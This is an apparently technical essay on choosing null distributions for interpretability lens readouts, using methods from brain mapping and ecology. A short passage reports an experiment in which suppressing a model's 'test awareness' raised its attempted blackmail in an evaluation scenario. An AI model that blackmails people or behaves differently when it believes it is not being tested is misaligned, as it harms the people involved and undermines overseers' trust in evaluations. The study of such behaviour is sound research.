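The null hypothesis is that the two words are equally broad, but they may differ in meaning and so in average direction. An ordinary permutation test pools the vectors, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes T. If the average directions differ, the vectors are not exchangeable, and each shuffled group mixes vectors from two regions. For example, if both words have r = 0.8 and their average directions are perpendicular, a large shuffled group has r of about 0.57 (0.8 × cos 45°), so it looks much broader than either word.

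Ehara argues that this extra spread causes false positives, but that can't be the whole explanation, because both shuffled groups become broader. If the groups are the same size, swapping them reverses the sign of T, so the shuffled values of T stay centred on zero. Mixing can only change how far these values vary around zero, and false positives increase if they vary too little. Whether they vary too little has to be tested experimentally.

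To repair the test, Ehara reflects one word's vectors so that their average direction matches the other's. If the two average directions are a and b, both of length 1, the Householder reflection is

H = I − 2vvᵀ / (vᵀv), where v = a − b

H acts as a mirror halfway between a and b, so Ha = b. A reflection preserves lengths and distances, so r for each word and the observed T stay the same, and only the shuffled values change. Ehara computes H once and reuses it for every shuffle, because otherwise the alignment would depend on the shuffled labels.

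Ehara tested the method on vectors from the language model ModernBERT, with text from the British National Corpus. He ranked words by breadth, drew 300 pairs at each distance from one to ten ranks apart, and treated the two words in each pair as equally broad. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the ordinary test rejected 4.0% of the pairs ten ranks apart and the aligned test 2.67%. The paper's headline reduction of 32.5% comes from this difference of 12 pairs against 8. The aligned test had fewer false positives at two of the other nine distances, more at one, and the same number at six. Over all 3,000 pairs, the reported rates imply 54 false positives for the ordinary test and 51 for the aligned one.

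Some of these rejections may be correct, since words ten ranks apart can differ slightly in breadth. WordNet, a database of word senses, lists different numbers of senses for the two words in five of the 12 pairs that the ordinary test rejected at that distance, and in five of the eight that the aligned test rejected. Alignment may therefore have removed mostly spurious results, but these counts are very small.

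In a further experiment at a nominal 5% significance level, with three combinations of model and corpus, the ordinary test did not produce too many false positives. It rejected 3.2% to 4.0% of the pairs treated as equal, compared with 2.2% to 2.4% for the aligned test. The aligned test also detected fewer of the differences treated as real, for example 4.6% instead of 9.0% in Japanese. The reasoning behind alignment is sound, but these results give little evidence that it makes much difference in practice. Alignment corrects only the average direction, so if one word's vectors form two clusters and the other's form one, the vectors are still not exchangeable after alignment.

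The same issue arises when comparing the spread of two sets of activations. For example, suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model's activations vary more on deceptive prompts than on honest ones. The two sets probably have different averages, so shuffling the labels tests more than the spread.

### The objection that geometry is signal

The strongest argument against geometry-preserving nulls is that the model learned the geometry. Training puts "operate" near "operates" because they have related meanings and uses. *Learning to Read Out* combined activations from eight stages of Pythia-1B's training with unembedding matrices from 32 stages, and found that later activations worked best with matrices from nearby stages. The activations and the matrix develop together, so a researcher who treats the matrix as a nuisance to control for may discard part of what the model has learned.

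The work on feature geometry has an example of such a loss. The original papers had whitened the token vectors, that is, transformed them to vary equally in every direction. Afterwards, the vectors for joy and sadness were roughly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

Whitening, however, alters the real vectors. A geometry-preserving null leaves them and their readout intact and gives the null draws the same geometry. Whether the geometry counts as evidence depends on the claim. If the claim is that GPT-2 has learned to group third-person verbs, the arrangement of the token vectors is the evidence, and the null should randomise it, for example with an untrained matrix. If the claim is that GPT-2 is processing a definition on this input, the null should keep the arrangement fixed, because it is the same for every input. The list of verbs that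 Marks got from a random vector supports only the first claim.

This reply works less well for the mean and covariance of the activations, which come from the model's states. Activations may vary a lot along a direction because the model uses it often. If food is such a direction, a null with the same covariance will often return lists of food words, and the hot dog list won't stand out. It would be fair to conclude that this input isn't unusual, but the model could still be representing food. A researcher could test this by removing the food direction from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions about the hot dog change.

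## How brain imaging built nulls for spatially smooth maps

Brain researchers have worked for more than a decade on what a null should keep fixed when neighbouring values are similar. A brain map gives a number for each location in the brain, such as the thickness of the cortex (the folded outer layer) or the activity of a gene. Nearby locations tend to have similar values, a property called spatial autocorrelation, which typically extends over tens of millimetres. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* (Koussis, Pang and colleagues, 2025) attributes it partly to biology, since gene activity changes gradually across the cortex, and partly to the smoothing that analysts apply to most images.

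Researchers compare brain maps to find out which properties vary together, usually by computing the correlation r over all locations. An ordinary permutation test shuffles one map's values among the locations. This destroys the map's smoothness, so the null distribution is much too narrow.

### Why unrelated smooth maps correlate

If two unrelated maps have N locations and no autocorrelation, r varies around zero with a variance of about 1/N. Smooth maps contain less information than N suggests. Let Aᵢⱼ be the correlation between the values at locations i and j in the first map, and Bᵢⱼ the same for the second. Then, approximately,

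var(r) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ

effective N = N² / (Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ)

Suppose 100 locations form ten blocks, and all ten locations in a block share one value. Each block adds 10 × 10 = 100 to the sum, so the effective N is 10,000/1,000 = 10. If a test assumes 100 independent locations, a correlation is significant at the 5% level when it is beyond about ±0.20. With only ten independent pairs of values, nearly 60% of unrelated maps exceed that cut-off. Measuring the same blocks at 1,000 locations lowers the cut-off to about ±0.06, and more than 85% of unrelated pairs exceed it.

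Real maps behave much like this example. *Null map performance*, a July 2026 benchmark from the brain-mapping software project NiSpace, puts the effective degrees of freedom at roughly ten, whether with 70 brain regions or 400. In *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020) correlated pairs of random maps that were as smooth as a real map of the cortex. A standard test that assumed almost 30,000 independent locations found 91% of the pairs significant at the 5% level.

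Ecologists had the same problem with the Mantel test, which they use to check whether sites that differ more in one variable also differ more in another. The test shuffles one variable among the sites. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of independent variables at 50 sites in a square one unit wide. The correlation between two sites fell with distance as exp(−distance/κ), so a larger κ meant a smoother variable. The test worked well without autocorrelation. At κ = 0.7, the strongest autocorrelation they tried, its false positive rate was between 25% and 40% instead of the nominal 5%. With 200 sites it reached 55%.

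Many ecologists thought they could avoid this with the partial Mantel test, which adjusts for the geographical distance between sites. It did little better in the simulations, because the adjustment removes only a linear trend and leaves most of the spatial structure. Guillot and Rousset also used the actual elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon with a simulated disease map as smooth as a real one. The partial test gave false positives 27.5% of the time.

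The null correlations averaged close to zero throughout, but those from shuffled data were not spread widely enough, so checking only the average would not have revealed the problem. In effect, the test was rejecting the hypothesis that the variables had no spatial structure, which nobody believed. Shuffling is safe if only one of the two variables is autocorrelated and both have the same statistical properties everywhere. This agrees with the formula, in which the sum is N if B is zero except where i = j.

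A significant result may no longer be significant when the random maps used as the null are as smooth as the real ones. Across 180 regions, Burt and colleagues found a correlation of −0.43 between the main pattern of gene activity and distance from the primary visual area. The standard p-value was 2.3 × 10⁻⁹, but it rose to 0.25 against smooth random maps. An MRI measure related to myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, was still significantly higher in sensory areas than in association areas, although the p-value rose from below 0.0001 to 0.01.

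### Four ways to make a surrogate map

A surrogate map is a random map with the same spatial autocorrelation as a real one. To test the correlation between two brain maps, researchers generate perhaps a thousand surrogates of one map and correlate each with the other to get the null distribution.

The most popular method is the spin test, as described by Alexander-Bloch and colleagues in 2018. It inflates the cortical surface into a sphere, rotates the sphere by a random angle and projects the values back. Each value keeps its neighbours on the sphere but moves to a new place.

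One difficulty is the medial wall, an area on the inner face of each hemisphere with no cortex and therefore no data. A rotation moves this hole onto the cortex and moves some real data into the wall. *Spatial null models*, the documentation for a comparison of these methods, describes several ways to handle this. Some versions drop the regions that the hole covers completely, so each surrogate has a different set of missing regions. Another fills them with the nearest available value, so some values appear twice and others not at all. Two more ignore the wall and reassign every value exactly once, so some values move further than the rotation would take them. The spin test also has no obvious equivalent for structures deep inside the brain.

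Variogram matching does not require projecting the map onto a sphere. A variogram, γ(h), is half the average squared difference between values at locations a distance h apart. It is nearly flat for a map with little autocorrelation and slopes upwards for a smooth one, according to the documentation for BrainSMASH, Burt and colleagues' software for the method. The method has four steps.

1. Shuffle the values of the real map x.
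2. Smooth the shuffled map by replacing each value with a weighted average over its k nearest neighbours, with closer neighbours counting more. Call the result x′.
3. Find the numbers α and β for which βγ[x′] + α comes closest to the variogram of x. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other values of k and keep the best fit.
4. Compute the surrogate as √|β| x′ + √|α| z, where z is independent random noise with variance 1.

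The last step works because the variogram depends on squared differences. Multiplying a map by √β multiplies its variogram by β, and adding independent noise with variance α raises the variogram by α at every distance. The method needs only a table of distances, so it also works for regions deep inside the brain. It assumes the values follow a normal distribution and the map is equally smooth everywhere, and it fits the variogram only over the shortest quarter of the distances.

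Moran spectral randomisation comes from ecology. It starts with a matrix that gives each pair of locations a weight, usually the inverse of their distance. The eigenvectors of this matrix are spatial patterns that range from broad gradients to fine speckle, and any map is a sum of these patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient. In the version that NiSpace uses, a surrogate keeps the size of each coefficient and randomises its sign. A very smooth map may depend mostly on two or three patterns, and three signs have only eight combinations, so a thousand surrogates of such a map are mostly slight variations on about eight maps.

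The newest of the four methods is the rotation of geometric eigenmodes, which Koussis and colleagues introduced under the name eigenstrapping. An eigenmode is a wave pattern that fits the shape of the cortex, much as a drumhead has its own patterns of vibration. Mathematically, it is a function ψ on the surface for which

Δψ = −λψ

Here Δ measures how a function curves along the surface, and a larger λ means a shorter wavelength. Modes with similar wavelengths form groups of three, five, seven and so on. The method writes the map as a weighted sum of modes. It rescales the modes in each group so that they are interchangeable, then mixes them with a random rotation drawn separately for that group. It then undoes the rescaling and adds up the modes with the original weights. The surrogate has the same amount of variation at each wavelength as the real map, so it is about equally smooth, but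 its peaks are in different places. The modes are computed on the cortex with the medial wall already cut out, so the hole stays in place.

The spin test and eigenmode rotation preserve different properties of a map. Koussis and colleagues applied both to a picture of a face projected onto the cortex. The spin test moved and distorted the face but preserved the relations among its features, while eigenmode rotation preserved the picture's smoothness but broke up the face.

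### How often the surrogates fail

Markello and Misic (2021), in *Comparing spatial null models for brain maps*, tested ten methods: two that ignore space, five versions of the spin test, two generations of Burt and colleagues' method, and Moran randomisation. They simulated brain maps by generating three-dimensional random fields and projecting them onto the cortex (*Simulated data analyses*). A parameter α set the smoothness, from 0 for pure noise to 3 for very smooth maps. They gave pairs of maps a correlation of 0.15 and discarded pairs that no longer had it after projection, so they knew the true correlation for each remaining pair.

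The two methods that ignored space gave far too many false positives. The others were more realistic, but their false-positive rates still exceeded the nominal rate, and their performance varied between types of analysis. Koussis and colleagues report that in earlier tests, false-positive rates at high smoothness were two to ten times as high as they should be.

Koussis and colleagues then ran their own comparison using a similar design, with 1,000 pairs of maps at each level of smoothness and a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. At α = 2, the actual rate was 5.0% for eigenmode rotation, 7.4% for the spin test and 29.2% for variogram matching. At α = 3, the rates were 5.2%, 12.3% and 36.3%. Variogram matching preserved smoothness over short distances but lost some of it over long ones, so its null distributions were too narrow.

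The winning method's developers produced these numbers, and they had to make choices for all three methods. For their own, they set the number of modes based on the smoothness of the simulated maps, using three to eight at α = 3. They tuned variogram matching by eye. Their method also has low power on smooth maps, where even a real correlation may fall inside the null distribution. This is probably unavoidable, since such maps contain few independent values.

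The choice of method also affects results on real data. Koussis and colleagues compared the main pattern of gene activity with a map of cognitive functions derived from many activation studies. The p-value was 0.008 with variogram matching, 0.062 with the spin test and 0.39 with eigenmode rotation. All three nulls are meant to preserve smoothness, but a researcher could report a clear result or none depending on which one they used.

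NiSpace found that plain shuffling gave false positives 60% to 70% of the time on realistically smooth maps. For α between 1 and 2, the false positive rate for Moran randomisation stayed within or close to the 3.1% to 6.9% range expected by chance. Every method did badly at α = 3. The spatial methods also gave too many false positives at α = 0, where the maps had no autocorrelation to preserve. NiSpace attributes this to the smoothness that the surrogates impose, although by the formula above, smoothing one map should not change the average spread of r when the other is pure noise. Eigenmode rotation did not show this excess in Koussis and colleagues' test, where its false positive rate was 5.3%.

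Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, traced the spin test's excess false positives to the projection from the folded cortex to a sphere rather than to the rotation. Any such projection stretches some distances and shrinks others. When they generated maps directly on a sphere, the false-positive rate was 5% at every level of smoothness, but when they generated them on the folded cortex, it rose with smoothness. Discarding the worst 77.5% of rotations brought the rate down to 5%. Discarding more made the test too strict, possibly because the remaining surrogates were too similar to the original map.

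### When smoothness varies from place to place

Bazinet and colleagues also point out that the surrogate methods assume the same autocorrelation throughout the cortex, which is probably wrong. This assumption can make the null too narrow. Suppose two unrelated maps have 100 locations each, and in both maps the left half consists of five blocks of ten equal values and the right half consists of independent values. The sum in the formula is 5 × 100 + 50 = 550, so r has a variance of 0.055 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Now suppose half the surrogates of the first map have their blocks on the right. For these, blocks in one map always line up with independent values in the other, so the sum is only 100 and the variance is 0.01. Over all surrogates, the standard deviation is 0.18 instead of 0.23, even though every surrogate contains the right blocks.

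Uneven smoothness also played a part in the best-known dispute about false positives in brain imaging. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures activity in small cubes of the brain called voxels. In cluster inference, researchers keep only the voxels above a threshold and then check whether any group of touching voxels is larger than chance would produce. Smoother noise produces larger clusters by chance. The leading software packages calculated how large these would be from a formula in which correlation in the noise falls off with distance along a bell curve, equally fast everywhere in the brain.

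Anders Eklund tested such software on scans of people who were resting, so any task effect it found was a false positive. *Spurious Positive Mapping of the Brain?* (Neuroskeptic, 2012) describes an early study that tested the package SPM8 on nearly 1,500 scans. In 2016, Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson published *Cluster failure*, which extended the test to group studies. They drew random groups from 499 healthy people, analysed the scans as if the people had done a task or the groups differed in some way, and repeated this almost three million times. About 5% of the analyses should have found a significant cluster, but with some packages and settings up to 70% did.

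A scan of a dead salmon had shown what happens without a correction for testing many voxels, but these packages included one. They also had methods for handling spatial autocorrelation, but Discover's *fMRI and false positives a basic flaw* reports that Eklund and his colleagues say these don't work properly. Spatial correlations extended further than the assumed bell curve allowed, and smoothness varied across the brain. When comparing two groups, shuffling the group labels, which leaves each person's image intact, gave error rates close to 5%.

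The replies narrowed the problem. The worst false-positive rates came from a lenient threshold, which kept every voxel with p below 0.01. At 0.001 the rates were much lower, though often still above 5%. Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who work on SPM, argued that the formula was always meant for strict thresholds and performs acceptably there. The developers of AFNI, another package, had fixed a bug that came to light during the study, but said the bug had made little difference. They also replaced the bell curve with one that has a longer tail. *Cluster failure* had originally questioned some 40,000 studies, a figure later withdrawn. Nichols later estimated that about 3,500 had the most serious problem.

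Scott Slotnick objected that a resting brain is still active, so the scans were not a true null. That activity may matter when researchers compare a single group with zero, but it can't easily explain false differences between two random groups, since it should average out between them. Readout baselines built from unrelated prompts have the same weakness.

### Genes that vary together

In the gene-category study by Fulcher and colleagues, similarity between genes took the place of smoothness. A short calculation shows why some categories were significant for nearly a quarter of the random maps. Suppose that a category has m genes, that each gene's score has variance 1, and that the scores have an average correlation of ρ with one another. The category's average score then has variance

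(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

This variance is 0.02 for 50 unrelated genes and 0.216 for 50 genes with ρ = 0.2, which makes the standard deviation 3.3 times as large. If genes outside the category are unrelated, a null that draws 50 of them at random uses the smaller variance. A result with a probability of one in 10,000 under this null will occur by chance about 13% of the time in a category with ρ = 0.2.

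Smooth maps cause the same kind of error. Burt and colleagues picked the 1,000 of about 16,000 genes that best matched a brain map and tested which categories those genes belonged to, then did the same for surrogate maps. Some categories were significant for at least 5% of the surrogates, even after a strict correction for the number of categories tested. They therefore compare a category's result on the real map with its results on surrogates.

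The same calculation applies to topical word lists. If h varies equally in every direction and the token vectors all have length 1, the correlation between two tokens' scores is the cosine between their vectors. For 50 food words with an average pairwise cosine of 0.2, the standard deviation of the average score is 3.3 times what it is for 50 unrelated words.

### From cortex to vocabulary

Most parts of the brain-mapping problem have a counterpart in a vocabulary readout, but the two differ in ways that affect which null to choose.

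| Brain imaging | Vocabulary readout | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Location on the cortex | Token | Distances on the cortex are physical; distances between tokens depend on the model and the measure |
| Brain map | Scores Uh for all tokens | A map can take any values; h has far fewer coordinates than there are tokens |
| Gene category | Topical word list | Databases define gene categories in advance; readers often choose a topic after seeing the list |
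| Spin test | Random rotation of h | A spin moves the same values to new places; a rotation produces new scores |
| Variogram matching | Matching the covariance of the activations | A variogram averages over all pairs at one distance; a covariance matrix treats each pair separately |
| Eigenmode rotation | Rotating h within groups of directions that have similar variance | Eigenmodes come from the shape of the cortex; these directions come from a sample of activations |

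The idea of an effective sample size carries over well to vocabulary readouts. Suppose a researcher correlates the scores from two readouts over all 50,257 GPT-2 tokens. In the largest GPT-2, h has 1,600 coordinates. If the token vectors, after subtracting their mean, were spread evenly in all directions, the correlation between the scores would equal the cosine between the two vectors being read. For unrelated random vectors, this cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√1600, or 0.025. A test that treats every token as independent would count any correlation beyond ±0.0087 as significant, and about 73% of unrelated pairs would pass. Real token vectors are spread less evenly, which lowers the effective sample size further.

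The analogy is weakest for distance. Researchers can measure how far apart two points on the cortex are without using the map. A vocabulary has no such surface, and the nearest neighbours of "run" may change if a researcher uses cosines instead of straight-line distances, subtracts the average vector, or includes the final normalisation weights. The model also learned these distances, so they may be part of the finding, whereas few brain researchers would count the distance between two points on the cortex as a finding.

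For a lens, however, there is no need to estimate smoothness from a map, because the token vectors determine it. If h has covariance S, and we set its mean aside, half the expected squared difference between the scores of tokens t and s is

½ (uₜ − uₛ)ᵀ S (uₜ − uₛ)

This serves the same purpose as the variogram, but it gives a separate value for every pair of tokens. A null that draws h with the right covariance therefore reproduces all of these values, even if some tokens sit in tight clusters of spelling variants and others are isolated. It doesn't have to assume equal smoothness everywhere, an assumption that causes trouble on the cortex. It also doesn't need a sphere, and there is no medial wall to handle.

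It would be a mistake to copy variogram matching literally by shuffling the 50,257 scores and smoothing them over neighbouring tokens. The same 1,600 numbers determine every score, so the lens could return almost none of the lists made this way.

Matching the covariance doesn't capture how a direction's variance is spread across inputs, which affects top-ten lists. Two directions can have the same variance even if one varies moderately on every input and the other is near zero on most inputs and very large on a few. Tokens aligned with the second direction will be absent from most lists and fill the top ten on the rest. A null that draws h from a normal distribution treats the two directions alike. The bell curve in cluster inference failed in a similar way, because the sizes of the largest clusters depended on features of the noise that the formula had simplified.

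Interpretability researchers can check for such failures much more easily than brain researchers, because they can run a model on as many unrelated inputs as they like. They can also plant an effect and check whether the test detects it. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, did this before testing TRIBE v2, a model that predicts fMRI responses to video, audio and text. Strawa ran the whole analysis, including the spin tests, on two artificial stand-ins for the model. One contained known maps of the visual field, which the analysis recovered almost perfectly. The other contained no maps, and most tests were correctly non-significant, but the test for distance from the centre of gaze was significant for one of four random seeds. This could have been chance, since four tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of at least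 one false positive. In TRIBE v2 itself, the result of the same test changed with the geometry of the rings in the video, and Strawa left that question open.

For a readout, the equivalent is to add a small amount of a known food direction to activations from unrelated text and see how often the test detects it. Running the test a few hundred times on the same activations without the addition shows whether p falls below 0.05 in about 5% of cases.

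## Nulls that randomise the direction

To test whether the readout of h is unusual, researchers can run the same lens on other vectors and compare the readouts. The result depends heavily on how those vectors are chosen. In the table, m and S are the mean and covariance of the layer's activations, S^(1/2) is the symmetric square root of S, and Q is a random rotation.

| Null | How to make it | What it keeps | What it loses |
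|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic vector | Draw every coordinate from a standard normal distribution; call the result z | The token vectors | Mean, covariance and length of the activations |
| Norm-matched vector | Rescale z to the length of h | The token vectors and the length of h | Mean and covariance |
| Gaussian draw | h′ = m + S^(1/2) z | Mean and covariance | Clusters, and directions that are active only occasionally |
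| Real vector | Take an activation or weight vector from elsewhere in the model | Whatever is typical of such vectors | Only what sets h apart from them |
| Rotated token vectors | Multiply every token vector by the same Q | Lengths of the token vectors and angles between them | Their alignment with the activations and the model's weights |
| Whiten, rotate, recolour | h′ = m + S^(1/2) Q S^(−1/2) (h − m) | Mean, covariance, and the distance of h from the mean relative to the usual variation | Alignment with individual directions |

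The first five appear in published work. The case for the sixth rests on its algebra.

### Random vectors and their length

An isotropic random vector is equally likely to point in any direction. This makes it a suitable null for claims about directions in general, such as that perturbing activations along one direction affects the model more than perturbing them along most others. It is less suitable for a readout, because it makes tokens aligned with the activations' mean or main directions look more surprising than they are.

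Rescaling the random vector to the length of h affects only one of the three lenses, the tuned lens. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens divide by the vector's overall size, so doubling a vector leaves its token list the same. The tuned lens adds its offset b before dividing, so a very short vector mostly returns the tokens that b favours.

Length matters more when researchers change the activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position while Claude narrated its stream of consciousness, and the narration lost most of its experiential language. Their controls changed the activations by the same amount at the same layers and positions. Some controls dampened the one or ten best-aligned vectors from a collection of the model's activations on unrelated text, so they matched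 the selection step as well as the size of the change. The controls left the language close to normal, so the size of the change alone does not explain the effect.

The experiment on test awareness has a weaker comparison. Removing the lens vectors for "fake", "fictional" and similar words raised attempted blackmail from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180, but the baseline runs had nothing removed. Removing lens vectors for equally many unrelated words, scaled to change the activations by the same amount, would show whether the choice of words mattered. It probably did, since explicit remarks that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, but the rise in blackmail is small enough that a general disturbance to the activations could account for some of it.

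### When a cosine of 0.10 is ordinary

Researchers often report the cosine between two directions instead of a list of words. For two isotropic vectors in d dimensions, the average absolute cosine is approximately

√(2 / (πd))

In 4,096 dimensions, the absolute cosine between two independent random directions averages about 0.012. A cosine of 0.10 is more than six standard deviations from zero, and fewer than one such pair in a billion would reach it.

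Activations that vary mostly along a few directions have larger cosines by chance. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of S, which are the variances along its principal directions. The effective dimension is

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

The effective dimension equals d if all the variances are the same. For two independent vectors with mean zero and this covariance, the average squared cosine is about one divided by the effective dimension. If the effective dimension is 50, replacing d with 50 in the first formula gives an average absolute cosine of about 0.11, and nearly half of all unrelated pairs have an absolute cosine above 0.10.

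In 4,096 dimensions, a single direction with 14% of the variance is enough to bring the effective dimension down to about 50, even if the rest of the variance is spread evenly. Activations with an effective dimension of 50 therefore need not lie in a 50-dimensional space. In this example, the average absolute cosine is about 0.09, lower than the formula gives, because the formula assumes the variance is divided evenly among 50 directions. Roughly three in ten unrelated pairs still exceed 0.10. The effective dimension is a useful warning, but it can't replace drawing null vectors and counting how many exceed the threshold.

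Both vectors have to come from the concentrated distribution. If one of them is isotropic, the average falls back to about 0.012, however concentrated the other is. A token vector u is neither, since it is fixed. Its cosine with a centred activation has a variance of about

uᵀSu / (‖u‖² tr S)

where tr S is the total variance. In the example with one dominant direction, a token vector along that direction has cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.37. For a token vector perpendicular to it, the figure is about 0.014. No single baseline fits both tokens.

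A shared mean m raises the cosines further. If m contributes half the average squared length of the activations, two unrelated activations have a cosine of about 0.5 before m is subtracted.

### A random baseline for counting

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) uses a random baseline to argue that the directions linear probes use to read a count are not aligned with the unembedding rows for numbers. In Qwen3-8B, probes recovered the number of items in a short passage almost perfectly, but the model chose the right digit only 13.7% of the time, even when restricted to digits. The average absolute cosine between the probes' weight vectors and the unembedding rows for the numbers 1 to 20 was 0.016, against 0.013 for random directions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. A permutation test gave p = 0.79.

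A large p-value doesn't establish that there is no alignment, but Garcia also ran an equivalence test and found the two sets of cosines statistically equivalent. The isotropic baseline is a demanding choice here because it produces such small cosines that even a slight alignment would stand out, whereas a null with the activations' covariance could hide one.

The weakness lies in the probe. Ridge regression, the method Garcia mainly used, computes its weights as

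w = (S + λI)⁻¹ c

where c records how each coordinate varies with the count and λ is a small constant. The inverse of S shrinks the weights along directions in which the activations vary a lot. The result, w, is a good direction for reading the count, but it isn't the direction in which the activations move when the count changes. That direction is c, and the model's score for a digit changes with the count according to the dot product of the digit's row with c.

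Garcia's results with other probes fit this explanation. In layers 31 to 35, the two methods that divide by the covariance gave average absolute cosines of 0.011 and 0.016. Two that do not (the difference between mean activations and the leading principal component) gave 0.038 and 0.040. Garcia describes all four as near or below random, but the last two are about three times the random baseline. The count direction may therefore be slightly aligned with the digit rows, though telling whether 0.04 is unusual would require a covariance-matched null.

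Such a null is even more necessary for the positive control. To show that alignment is possible in 4,096 dimensions, Garcia trained a probe for the token the model was about to predict, and its cosine with the output rows was 0.115. This is far outside the isotropic null but ordinary if both vectors come from a distribution with an effective dimension of 50. Elsewhere, Garcia describes count probes for natural and synthetic prompts as "nearly orthogonal" because their cosine is 0.114. Nearly equal cosines can support these opposite conclusions only if the two comparisons have different null distributions.

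Ratios to the random average can also mislead. In one comparison, the count probe's cosine with the digit rows was 0.027 in the 8-billion-parameter model (2.2 times the random average) and 0.006 in the 14-billion-parameter model (0.57 times). The second result is weak evidence for Garcia's conclusion that the larger model's directions are more orthogonal than chance, because about a third of isotropic vectors in that model's 5,120 dimensions would have an absolute cosine of 0.006 or less with any given row. Averaging over the nine digits adds little information because their rows are so similar, with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.735 in the smaller model.

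Garcia also projected 10,000 random unit vectors onto Qwen3-8B's vocabulary. Digits never ranked first, which Garcia attributes to their relatively short token vectors. But if all 151,936 tokens were equally likely to rank first, one of the nine digits would do so only about 0.6 times in 10,000 draws, so zero is the most likely result. A second experiment gives better evidence that vector length kept digits from ranking first. Doubling or tripling the length of the digit vectors, without changing their directions, raised accuracy over the full vocabulary from 0% to about 26.5%, which matched the accuracy when only digits were allowed.

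A direction can affect a model's output even when its readout is no better than chance. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are average differences between activations with and without worked examples of a task. Adding such a vector can make a model perform the task without examples. Some function vectors did this with over 90% accuracy, yet the lens's top 50 tokens for them included fragments such as "deo" and "aday" and hardly any correct answers. The lens skips the later layers, which turn the added vector into an answer.

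### How many lens vectors are active

Gurnee and colleagues used random directions to estimate how much of an activation their lens vectors account for. They fitted each activation with a weighted sum of K lens vectors and increased K until adding another lens vector improved the fit less than adding another vector from a random set of the same size did. In the middle layers, the median K was about 25. The 25 vectors explained less than 10% of the activations' variance beyond what the random set did.

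The subtraction is essential because a large set of random vectors can partly fit any activation. Claude's dimensions are not public, but suppose there are 50,257 isotropic random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The best match for any given activation has a cosine of about 0.066 and explains roughly 0.4% of its squared length, and the best 25 together explain about 7%. Without a control, researchers could mistake those 25 for a meaningful set of words.

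The control therefore rules out the explanation that any equally large set of directions would fit as well. Whether it rules out anything more depends on how the random set was drawn. In defining the measure, Gurnee and colleagues specify only that the set contains random directions and has the same size, not whether it also matches the lens vectors' covariance or the angles between them.

If the set is isotropic, lens vectors can beat it just by leaning towards the activations' mean or a high-variance direction, without matching any particular activation. With one direction holding 14% of the variance, this could produce an excess of several per cent. To test for this, researchers could check whether the same lens vectors recur on unrelated texts, or run the whole procedure on Gaussian draws with the activations' mean and covariance. If the draws also gave a K of about 25, it would reflect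 the layer rather than what the model is representing at that moment.

The upper limit of 10% is more reliable than the count of 25. A control concentrated in the same directions as the activations would explain more of the variance and leave a smaller excess. A control that included the near-duplicates among lens vectors would explain slightly less. If the 50,257 vectors amounted to only 10,000 distinct ones, the best 25 would explain about 6% instead of 7%. Either way, a few words from the lens leave most of each activation unexplained.

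Twenty-five active vectors can also represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were among the top 25 tokens in at least one middle layer, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words in the category appeared within the first few items, including words Claude had not yet read.

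### Amplified and rotated lens vectors

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model's weights act differently on lens vectors. They passed unit vectors through the next layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately, and measured the length of the output. They defined a gain of 1 as the median output length for isotropic vectors. For lens vectors, the gain was near 1 in the early layers and rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers.

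This result rules out the MLP amplifying all directions equally, but the MLP might still amplify many learned directions more than isotropic noise. Two further comparisons partly address this objection. The vectors that individual neurons in the preceding MLP add to the stream had a gain near 1 throughout. The half of sparse autoencoder features with the least sharply peaked lens readouts also had a gain near 1 throughout, while the features with the most sharply peaked readouts had the highest gain. A direction therefore doesn't have high gain just because the model uses it.

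How the lens vectors are computed could still explain some of the gain. The Jacobian J in vₜ = Jᵀuₜ includes the effect of changes that pass through the very MLP being tested, so lens vectors will tend to point in directions to which that MLP is sensitive. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same construction gives a gain near 1 in early layers. A suitable control would rotate the token vectors before applying J:

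vₜ′ = Jᵀ Q uₜ

These vectors keep the sensitivity built into J but no longer correspond to words. If their gain were also about 10, the MLP would be amplifying directions that affect the output, whether or not they correspond to words.

Gurnee and colleagues used a random rotation as a control in a test of attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another. They looked for heads that pass on lens vectors strongly and whose output for each vector resembles that vector more than the others. For the control, they multiplied all the lens vectors by one fixed random rotation Q, giving Q Jᵀuₜ. They then picked the best 1% of heads separately for each set of vectors, so heads that scored well by chance were equally likely to be picked for either set. The heads picked for the real lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those picked for the rotated ones.

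Rotation preserves the lengths of the lens vectors and the angles between them. A head that copied every direction equally well would keep the rotated vectors just as recognisable as the real ones. The control therefore rules out these lengths and angles as the source of the scores. It does not show whether other directions that matter to the output would score as well, since rotation also moves the vectors away from the directions that the weights read.

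A single rotation also gives only one null draw, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. In practice, a score averaged over thousands of vectors may vary little between rotations, but running a few more rotations would show whether it does.

Turning off the selected heads gave separate evidence that they matter. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after turning off random heads from the same layers.

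For an ordinary readout of one vector, rotating the tokens is not a new null at all, because

(Q vₜ) · h = vₜ · (Qᵀ h)

Rotating every token vector gives the same scores as rotating h the other way, and a randomly rotated h is an isotropic vector with the length of h. The method therefore has the same flaw as isotropic noise, although it appears to preserve more geometry. It gives a different null only when the statistic involves several activations or, as with the attention heads, the model's weights.

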